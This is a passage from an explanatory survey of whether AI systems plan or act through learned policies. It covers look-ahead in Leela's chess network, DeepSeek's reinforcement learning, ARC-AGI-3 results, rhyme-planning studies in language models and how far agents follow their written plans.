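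To check that these readouts were meaningful, the researchers played them against one another in a tournament. The readout from before the first layer had an Elo rating of 351. Ratings stayed close to 1,000 through the middle layers, then rose to 1,670 after the penultimate layer and 2,268 for the full network.

The preferred move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle, Black must sacrifice a knight on g3 and then give checkmate with a rook on h6. Before the first layer, the readout favours queen moves. In the early layers it favours captures, and about two thirds of the way through it favours a queen check that loses the queen. Two layers before the end, it gives 52 per cent to the rook move, which is the mating move played one turn too early. The knight sacrifice leads in several of the layers in between, and has 88 per cent in the final output. This does not look like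 an orderly search, but the readout shows only what the last part of the network would output if it were given the intermediate activations.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues report 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first after some layer but not in its final output. They selected these puzzles by much the same rules as the original look-ahead puzzles. The network solved another 23,601 puzzles that met those rules. Nearly half of the solutions to the 8,648 failed puzzles end in checkmate.

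When the researchers repeated the earlier tests on the lost puzzles, they found similar evidence of look-ahead. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle layers, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9 per cent of the lost puzzles that they could patch.

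To test whether the right move depended on look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 of these puzzles in which that move still ranked first after the penultimate layer, and cut the link from the third move's square to the first in the layer-12 head. The right move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all the head's other links instead. Cutting the same link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These are minimum estimates of how often the move depended on look-ahead, because the information can travel by other routes. Even so, something other than look-ahead may have put the right move first in many of the puzzles.

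The move that replaces the solution is usually safer. In 87.3 per cent of the lost puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers measured this tendency with the handwritten formulas that an old version of Stockfish used to score features such as king safety and threats. In the last few layers, the network shifts towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

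The researchers then steered the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activity after the penultimate layer. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost puzzles. They had chosen the direction and strength of the steering on a different set of puzzles, so they had not tuned it to these.

Steering does not fully establish that the network finds these solutions by looking ahead and then overrides them. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a bolder network should solve more of them whatever caused its earlier failures. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved without it, where there was no earlier solution to recover. Across that set, the steered network solved 519 puzzles that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. The final layer, where most of the override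 seems to happen, also adds about 600 points to the network's rating, so it must usually help.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the lost puzzles through the search that had generated Leela's training data, and it gave the right move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits. A network that imitated this search perfectly would have played that move, so the training target was not at fault. The researchers think such positions were too rare in training to outweigh the network's tendency to play safely, which is sensible in most games.

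Ordinary search also solves most of the lost puzzles. Leela found the right move in 53.7 per cent of them with a limit of eight positions per search, and in 92 per cent with a limit of 128. A tree search that starts with a bad preference may take longer to find a winning line, but it usually still finds one, a safeguard that the look-ahead inside the network lacks.

### Separate pathways for candidate moves

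In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a larger Leela network. They approximated each layer with thousands of simpler components called features, only a few dozen of which are active on any one square. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "the player has a pawn here" or "a knight could reach this square". They removed features one at a time to trace which ones affect the probability of a given move and how those features affect one another.

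The researchers compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two most probable moves in a position. On average, the two moves shared 7.05 per cent of their combined features, and 1.63 per cent when the network strongly preferred one. The network therefore seems to process candidate moves side by side, through largely separate pathways, whereas a tree search examines one line after another. Separate rules of thumb for each move would also produce low overlap, so low overlap is not in itself evidence of look-ahead.

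Some pathways do include look-ahead. In a position with the same solution as the knight puzzle, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and later features carried this information back to g6. Lin and colleagues thus confirmed the earlier finding with a different network and method.

They also describe a position in which the network misses a checkmate in one move. White can mate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. A black rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's own knight on g7 blocks it. The network gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, less than it gave a pawn capture on g7.

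The network represented some of the relevant facts. When the researchers copied the feature for the rook's coverage from g7 to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent. But a white pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, had a much larger effect. The table gives the probability of each move in per cent.

| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | With the feature for that pawn erased |
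|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7 (checkmate) | 28.8 | 91.7 | 90.6 |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Lin and colleagues suggest that the g2 pawn makes White's position seem secure, which favours a more cautious move. They have strong evidence that the pawn matters but weaker evidence for this explanation. When they altered the later features that supposedly transmit the pawn's influence, the probabilities changed by less than four percentage points.

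On large samples of puzzles, the network solved 99.6 per cent of those with a mate in one move, 97 per cent with a mate in two, and 70.7 per cent with a mate in five. But a procedure that tried every legal move and checked for checkmate would never miss a mate in one.

### Planning, or one influence among several

In the selected puzzles, Leela's network appears to meet two of the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set for planning, because it represents future moves and these representations influence its choice. The remaining condition is that the network evaluates its plans, and the heads that follow a piece beyond the third move are some evidence that it does. But nobody has located a value for each line inside the network, or a step that selects the line with the highest value.

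On a weaker reading, the network combines look-ahead with many other learned responses, any of which may decide the move. This reading fits the evidence better because it explains why a solution can vanish while the look-ahead behind it still works, and why a pawn with no part in a mate can determine whether the network plays the mate. It also allows that the network may plan in some positions and not in others.

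On this reading, the network partly resembles Pengi, where some patches of circuitry proposed actions and others counted against them. But some of the influences on Leela's choice depend on future moves, which Pengi never represented. The lost puzzles also partly fit the plan-as-resource claim, since the network represents a line of play without having to follow it. They are poor evidence that it uses its plans well, though, because it abandons a winning line.

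Jenner and colleagues point out that the network Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may look ahead too. It is therefore unclear whether its success without search supports the sufficiency claim.

### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

We cannot tell from these results how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. Puzzles are unusual positions, and Jenner and colleagues kept only one in forty. They removed puzzles that a small network could solve, which made look-ahead more likely in the rest. They also removed those that Leela failed, which selected for cases in which look-ahead worked. The filter also favoured sacrifices. The first two moves end on the same square in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, and the signs of look-ahead are stronger in such puzzles.

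The filter could also hide some look-ahead, because it would have removed any puzzle where a large network looks ahead to find a move that a small one finds by a rule of thumb.

The probe's 92 per cent accuracy therefore does not measure the share of positions in which the network looks ahead. Sandmann and colleagues report a figure closer to that share, 85.9 per cent, but it covers only the 5,597 lost puzzles that suited the patching test. They counted the network as looking ahead in a puzzle if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95 per cent of patches to random squares. About one puzzle in twenty would meet that standard by chance.

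Surveying ordinary positions would also be difficult because researchers have to know which future move to look for before they can patch or probe for it. In a forced puzzle they know the move, but a quiet position may have a dozen reasonable continuations, and a negative result could mean only that the network was following a line nobody had tested.

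## Which approach leading AI systems use

Anyone can download Leela or Stockfish and check whether it searches, but the developers of the most widely used AI systems disclose much less. Their disclosures suggest that learned policies choose most of the actions, combined with varying amounts of search. Language-model agents, which write code and operate computers, reason in text before they act, and developers sometimes have them make many attempts and keep one. In mathematics, general language models have largely overtaken a system that searched for proofs step by step. Robots mostly run direct policies, although some plan with learned world models.

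The Chinese company DeepSeek has published its training method in detail, so its account is the best guide to what the others probably do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) confirms that OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages before they reply or act, but gives no training procedure. Anthropic has not explained why Claude Opus 5 did so much better than earlier models on the same benchmark in July, though The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* names reinforcement learning as a plausible cause. The strongest models therefore probably learn roughly as DeepSeek's did, but this has not been established.

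### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A language model fits the definition of a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers first train the model to predict human writing. They then apply reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check, such as a maths question with a known result or a coding task with tests.

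In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company explains how it trained a model called R1-Zero this way. The model makes 16 attempts at each question. A program rewards an attempt for a correct final answer and for following the required format, and ignores the reasoning in between. The algorithm then calculates each attempt's advantage, or how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

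Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is weighted more heavily. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

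Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the other attempts. It also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Since all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, training reinforces any mistaken steps in a solution that reaches the right answer. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps.

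This is model-free reinforcement learning because no component learns to predict what the environment will do next. The algorithm needs only the attempts and their scores. It uses the group's average score in place of a trained value network and, unlike AlphaZero, doesn't use search to find better answers for the model to imitate.

But the label means less here than it does for an Atari game. When a model works on a maths question, each new state is just the previous text plus one token, so a world model would have little to predict. The model has also already learned to predict an enormous amount of text, including descriptions of what happens when people act. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME in its smaller models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and worked only in larger ones. Reinforcement learning seems to build on what the model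 learned from human writing, much of which came from people who planned. R1-Zero is therefore weaker evidence that skill can develop without planning than the Generals.io policy, which learned only from its own games.

### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaZero. It had the model divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, so that a Monte Carlo tree search could treat each step as a move. A previously trained value network guided the search towards promising steps. DeepSeek then trained both the model and the value network on the answers the search found, and planned to repeat the cycle.

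The cycle did not scale up. A chess position has about thirty legal moves, but a reasoning step can continue in a practically unlimited number of ways. DeepSeek capped the number of continuations from each step, which could leave the search stuck with the best of a poor set. The value network was a bigger problem. It guided every step of the search, so its mistakes affected everything the model learned from. DeepSeek could not train it to judge unfinished reasoning reliably enough for the model to improve from one round to the next.

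DeepSeek cautions that its failure doesn't show that the approach can't work. It also reports that tree search can improve a finished model's answers if a good value network is available. Others have continued to use tree search in training. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds a tree of reasoning steps during reinforcement learning. In each round, it compares the unexplored ends of all the branches and extends one, rather than starting at the question and working down.

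The episode illustrates how hard it is to evaluate a half-finished argument, which may look hopeless until the step that completes it. It is weaker evidence about the value of looking ahead.

### Sampling many answers and choosing one

Majority voting is a simpler kind of search that needs no value network. When DeepSeek had the finished R1 model answer each AIME question many times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent. The policy did not change, but a separate procedure used it to generate candidate answers and selected one before submitting anything. This is search in the sense used here, though a crude form, because the attempts are independent and none can build on a promising start made by another.

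The benefit of sampling many attempts depends heavily on the policy. With 64 attempts, R1 found the right answer at least once for 90 per cent of the questions, so a perfect judge choosing among the attempts could have improved the score slightly more than the vote did. The same number of attempts raised the score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning, only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent.

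A coding agent can do better than a vote by running each candidate program against tests, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. This works only where attempts take few resources and can be undone. An agent can't send ten versions of an email to see which gets the best reply, so it must either predict the results or trust its first response. Irreversible actions are also why Jonsson and Bäckström's planning problems were so hard for a stored policy.

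### From proof search to general models in mathematics

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof resembles AlphaZero more closely than R1 does. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems and a companion geometry program solved a fourth, for a combined silver-medal score. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. The equivalent of a chess position is a list of statements still to prove, and the equivalent of a move is a proof step. Lean calculates exactly what remains to be proved after each step, so it serves as a perfect world model, as the rules of chess do for AlphaZero. As in AlphaZero, a network guides a tree search. Unlike a chess move, a proof step can split one statement into several, all of which then need proofs.

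For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations of each one and trained on them for days before finding a proof. Planning and training are hard to separate in this case because the program was changing its policy to make one decision.

A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Google said its model explored several lines of solution in parallel. OpenAI said that by July 2026 its general model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about whether certain networks always have a set of loops that uses every link exactly twice.

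Lean is still used, but often to check attempts rather than to support a tree search over individual steps. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that a team of 1,000 agents running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 translated the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours. Lean can reject any part that doesn't hold up, so the agents can make many attempts and keep the ones that pass. How the agents organised themselves matters more for the dispute about plans. They might have followed an outline from the start, revised it as parts failed, or picked up whatever needed doing next, and we can't tell which from the finishing time.

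### Direct policies and world models in robotics

Many current robots run vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and output movements. An influential example is π0, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024. It outputs 50 movements at a time, and robots that make 50 movements a second perform 25 of them before the model takes in new camera images. For half a second, then, the robot carries out a stored sequence without checking it, which is what Agre disliked about executives. This rarely matters when the robot is folding a shirt, but it might matter more around something that moves on its own, like a bee in the game Pengo.

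Physical Intelligence trained its robot-control model π0 mainly by having it imitate people operating robots, so its success isn't evidence about reinforcement learning. The company added reinforcement learning from the robot's own practice in a 2025 successor, which worked more than twice as fast on some of the hardest tasks.

Other groups use learned world models, but at different times. Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, learned a model of the game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then trained a policy by reinforcement learning inside that model. Without having practised in the real game, the policy obtained diamonds there, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 is model-based, but it uses the model only to supply experience during training, and its policy acts without decision-time planning.

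Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, plans as it acts. It learned from more than a million hours of video, and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings, to predict how an arm's movements change the scene. Given a picture of the goal, it predicts the results of possible sequences of movements and chooses the sequence whose result looks most like the picture. The robot makes the first movement, and then the program plans again. The look-ahead agent on the grid uses the same method. Planning takes V-JEPA 2 about 16 seconds per movement, whereas a direct policy is fast enough to catch something that slips.

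Anthropic says, in an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, that its general language model Claude Fable 5.2 can also control robots on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most systems built specifically for robots. This suggests that an agent can do well at such tasks without a purpose-built physical world model, but it doesn't show what Fable predicts internally before moving an arm.

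### ARC-AGI-3

Most of these systems trained on tasks much like the ones they perform. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of how agents act in unfamiliar surroundings. The test consists of puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody tells it what these actions do or how to win. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. People with no training can solve every game.

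The ARC-AGI-3 score for each level is (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent.

The table shows how quickly scores rose in 2026. The standard setup is ARC Prize's own, and the other lets a model use its developer's system for managing memory.

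| Month | Model | Standard setup (%) | Developer's setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 97.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best model tested at launch. ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the setup, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent. Several models from smaller developers remain below 10 per cent.

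These scores count only actions, so the time a model spends thinking between moves doesn't affect them. The games are also turn-based, so nothing changes until the agent acts. The designers chose this to test reasoning rather than reflexes, and it makes ARC-AGI-3 almost the opposite of Pengo, where a plan goes out of date while the penguin is walking. High scores show that agents can master unfamiliar games when they have time to deliberate, but not how well the same agents would play without that time.

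Memory has a large effect on the results. OpenAI found that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The experiment doesn't show that plans in particular raised the score, because the reasoning also contained whatever the model had learned about the rules.

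ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. With the developer's setup, the model scored 96.7 per cent at the level called "none" and 99.9 per cent at "high". The "none" setting doesn't prevent a model from writing a plan in its ordinary output or computing one inside the network, so the small gap between the scores doesn't show that deliberation hardly matters.

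Recordings of play reveal more about method than scores do. In May, ARC Prize had reviewed 160 recordings for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to find out how two weak models had failed. GPT-6 Astra's notes contained objects, coordinates, rules and ordered lists of steps in its own shorthand. When testers let it run code, it wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened. In that setup, the system included explicit planners and a world model that no engineer had added.

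### Whether designers should build planning in

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the best-known case for building planning into AI systems. He left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that the company has raised $1.03 billion to develop systems that can reason and plan. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. In his lectures, he has long advised engineers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a learned model, because trial and error takes too much data.

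LeCun repeated his case in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, which he thinks involve predictable sequences. Most events in the physical world are harder to predict than text, so he wants systems that learn physical cause and effect and use it to predict the results of their actions.

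The usual argument against built-in structure comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods based on researchers' own understanding of a problem help at first but eventually lose to general methods that can use more computation. Alex Albert of Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". But Sutton named two general methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning. He was arguing against handcrafted knowledge, which could include a programmer's list of plans but doesn't include planning itself.

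David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that agents should learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. They suggested that an agent could test its reasoning against reality by building a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions. LeCun, Sutton and Silver all see a use for world models, and none of them defends the no-model claim. They disagree about how an agent should learn and how much of its structure its designers should fix.

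ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence for both sides. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues added a planning system to existing models (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against the moves so far, and uses it to plan. With its parameters unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games, compared with the 38 per cent that OpenAI had achieved with better memory alone. The comparison favours the planning system because Zeng and colleagues replayed the weaker games with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score, but replays alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

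Two months later, without that system, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on games outside the public set. Sutton would expect this, because a more general model succeeded without the help that engineers had designed for its predecessor. The result is less damaging to LeCun, because the games follow fixed rules and never surprise a player who has understood them, while his argument is about less predictable settings such as roads and kitchens.

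### One model, two kinds of program

GPT-6 Astra wrote planners for the maze, but it can also write programs much closer to Pengi. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave it the source code of various games and control tasks and had it write a program for each one. The model could test and revise its programs, but the final versions ran without it.

In one of these programs, for StarCraft battles, a unit retreats when the nearest visible enemy of a certain type comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 for a few moments after the unit attacks. Otherwise, the unit attacks any target in range. Together the rules produce a cycle of shooting and backing away, much like Spector's two rules for Pengo. "The nearest visible enemy" is also a deictic description.

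The programs did better than model-free reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks. In a game about finding a key and opening a door, the model needed 1,789 practice steps to write a good program, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, an earlier version of Dreamer 4. The programs did worse on tasks that require precise continuous movement, such as walking and manipulating objects with a robotic hand, where exact rules are hard to write down.

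The StarCraft rules, like Pengi, give the sufficiency claim only limited support, because their author, a language model, studied the game before writing them. Classifying GPT-6 Astra itself as a planner or a policy would be misleading, because it can write either kind of program.

The popularity of model-free training is weak evidence about whether AI systems plan, because developers choose a training method largely for its cost and reliability. DeepSeek dropped tree search because it couldn't train a good enough value network, not because it had found that its models could reason without looking ahead. Model-free training can also produce a network that plans internally, as it did with the Sokoban network. Outsiders can look for such plans in DeepSeek's models, whose parameters are public, but only the developers can do so in GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

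## Written and unwritten plans in language models

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what happens inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it writes rhyming couplets. A language model produces text one token at a time, so it might ignore the rhyme until it reaches the last word of a line. Alternatively, it might choose the rhyme before it starts the line.

The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke the network's activity down into features, much as Lin and colleagues did with Leela. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also strengthened features that tend to come before comparisons, which helps explain why Claude wrote "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude instead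 wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the middle of the line as well as its end.

Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the researchers also added features for a chosen word in 25 poems, and that Claude ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, this kind of intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

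These interventions show that Claude can choose an ending word and write towards it. Bush and colleagues, who studied the Sokoban network, defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, so a single word would not qualify. The word is more like the destination of Suchman's Trukese navigator, who knows where he is going and works out each move on the way.

### The same test in other models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's parameters, so they have looked for the same behaviour in models whose parameters are public. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how a model's activity at the end of a line differs between two rhyme sounds, then added that difference to its activity as it read a new first line. In most models, the second line then rhymed with the new sound about as often as the model's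 second lines normally rhyme with the first. One model had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a different sound, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

By itself, a change of rhyme is weak evidence of planning. In most of the models, the steering had a strong effect only at the last word of the first line, where it may have changed the sound that the second line had to match. A model that improvised would also change its rhyme, because it would use the sound of that word when it needed a rhyme.

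Maar and colleagues therefore tested the words before the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All 23 models produced the original rhyming word more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found much less planning when they compared lines directly. They steered Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters towards a new rhyme and found that the resulting line made that rhyme little easier to reach than the original line did. The usual mechanism was closer to improvisation, with the network copying the sound from the end of the first line as the second neared its end.

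The same models could plan a word or two ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an", and switching off its "accountant" features made that choice less likely. The smallest models always chose "a". Mid-sized models often failed, but did much better when Hanna and Ameisen amplified the same kind of features.

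Size alone doesn't explain which models plan their rhymes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three families of models and found that the coming rhyme was readable at the line break in the largest model of each family. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples, although they used only five pairs of prompts. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it had almost no effect, because the model was still taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line and not from the information the probe had found at the line break.

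Small models seem to improvise most of the time. Jacopin tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters each. When he inserted a word at the line break of a poem, it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. He thinks this limits how widely Anthropic's finding applies, but his method could have missed a plan stored in some other form.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected its output only when it reached that word. The same model planned in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. The feature for "1" was active before the model had finished naming the list. When the researchers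 suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket early and wrote a program that failed its tests. The model improvised on other tasks, and sometimes on the next token.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, but Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it might encourage planning more than ordinary training does. In ordinary training, a model that should have written "an" is given the correct word before it predicts the next one, so failing to plan brings only a small penalty. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes.

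### How far ahead a model can plan without writing

Rhymes are a poor measure of how far a model can plan, because a poet can recover from a bad start. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle that doesn't allow recovery. Suppose two paths leave a starting point, one through A, B and C, and the other through D, E and F. The model reads a list of the links and has to name the first stop on the way to F. Nothing near the start distinguishes the two paths, so the natural method is to trace back from F to E to D. Longer paths require more steps, and the model must do them all before it writes its one-word answer.

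Xu and colleagues trained each model on paths of a single length and gave it only the correct answers to learn from. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to plan three steps ahead, and the much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to plan five. The researchers couldn't retrain GPT-5.4, but with worked examples in its prompt and its written reasoning turned off, it planned seven steps ahead. Increasing a model's size raised the number of paths it could handle much more than the length of those paths.

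Even these figures are generous, since a model only had to do better than guessing for some number of paths. But much of the difficulty was in discovering the method. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, while models trained on eight-step problems from the start learned nothing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed short problems with long ones.

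The training objective matters too. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on similar puzzles with two paths. Networks trained to predict only the next token reached 50 per cent accuracy, which is chance, while those trained to predict the next two tokens at once reached 100 per cent. On 3SAT, the problem behind Jonsson and Bäckström's theorem, training networks to predict seven tokens at once raised accuracy from 10 to 87 per cent. When tested, all these networks still wrote one token at a time. The seven-step limit therefore applies to particular models trained in particular ways, and is weak evidence of what a network could learn.

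A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in one pass when each depends on the one before. Writing out its reasoning lets it get around this limit. If it writes that E leads to F, then E becomes part of its input, and the next pass can look for whatever leads to E. The number of steps can therefore grow with the length of the text. The Sokoban network similarly gained time to compute when it paced around before touching a box.

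Xu and colleagues' models, when trained to write out their reasoning, solved 20-step paths, the longest tested, after only 20 parameter updates. This result overstates the benefit of writing alone, because the training text also showed the models how to trace a path backwards. But it shows that the task is easy for a model that has been taught the method and can write out its reasoning.

### Reasoning between actions

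Agents usually write short passages between actions. A coding agent might note that a date function looks suspicious, open the file, find that the function is fine, and write a new guess based on what it has seen. Engineers call this loop of reasoning, action and observation ReAct. Alternatively, an agent can write a whole plan first and then carry it out, which resembles the division between a classical planner and its executive.

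In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared several agent designs. One agent used the ReAct loop with no overall plan. Another wrote a plan and kept it in view, but the program didn't make the agent follow it. A third wrote a plan that the program enforced without allowing revisions. A fourth could revise the rest of its plan after each step. The table gives success rates in per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of their three models.

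| Task | No plan | Plan as advice | Fixed plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

For this model, revising the plan was always slightly better than sticking to it. Across all three models and four sets of tasks, however, revising was better in only seven of the twelve comparisons. A fixed plan also beat having no plan in seven of the twelve. Fixed plans probably did better than a reader of Agre and Chapman would expect, but these tasks suit them fairly well, because little changes in a simulated kitchen or a folder of code unless the agent changes it.

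Two methods that were more elaborate often did better. Dividing the household tasks into subgoals raised DeepSeek's success rate to 84 per cent, and trying several plans and keeping the best result raised it to 92 per cent. Trying several plans may have helped largely because it allowed extra attempts, since the agent with subgoals reached 96 per cent when it could retry three times.

How often an agent should plan is a separate question. According to *Learning When to Plan* (2025), a new plan is worth making only if the expected improvement outweighs the computation and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. Jonsson and Bäckström's light-switch agent is an extreme case of that instability. In the 2025 paper, agents trained to make a plan, carry it out and replan only when necessary outperformed agents that did not plan.

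### Whether agents follow their plans

Agents that write plans down ought to make the plan-as-resource claim easy to test, but direct studies are still few.

Oota and colleagues checked whether agents that had a plan only as advice carried out its steps in order, allowing for extra actions between steps. The agents did so in 42 to 68 per cent of runs on WebArena, depending on the model, and in 12 to 25 per cent on software repairs. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but at most 21 per cent of those with six or seven. These figures are rough, because the automatic check's results matched human judgements only modestly, and the human judges agreed only modestly with each other.

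Oota and colleagues treat these departures from the plan as failures of execution. Someone following Agre's directions to the subway would also fail their check after skipping a step for good reason. A low score could therefore mean either that an agent adapted its plan sensibly or that it forgot the plan.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating adaptation from forgetting in *From Plan to Action*, although they studied plans that people had written for the agents. They examined 21,120 attempts by agents running on four models to fix software. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change. In other runs, the researchers removed the plan, left out a step, added one, reordered the steps, or repeated the plan to the agent every five actions.

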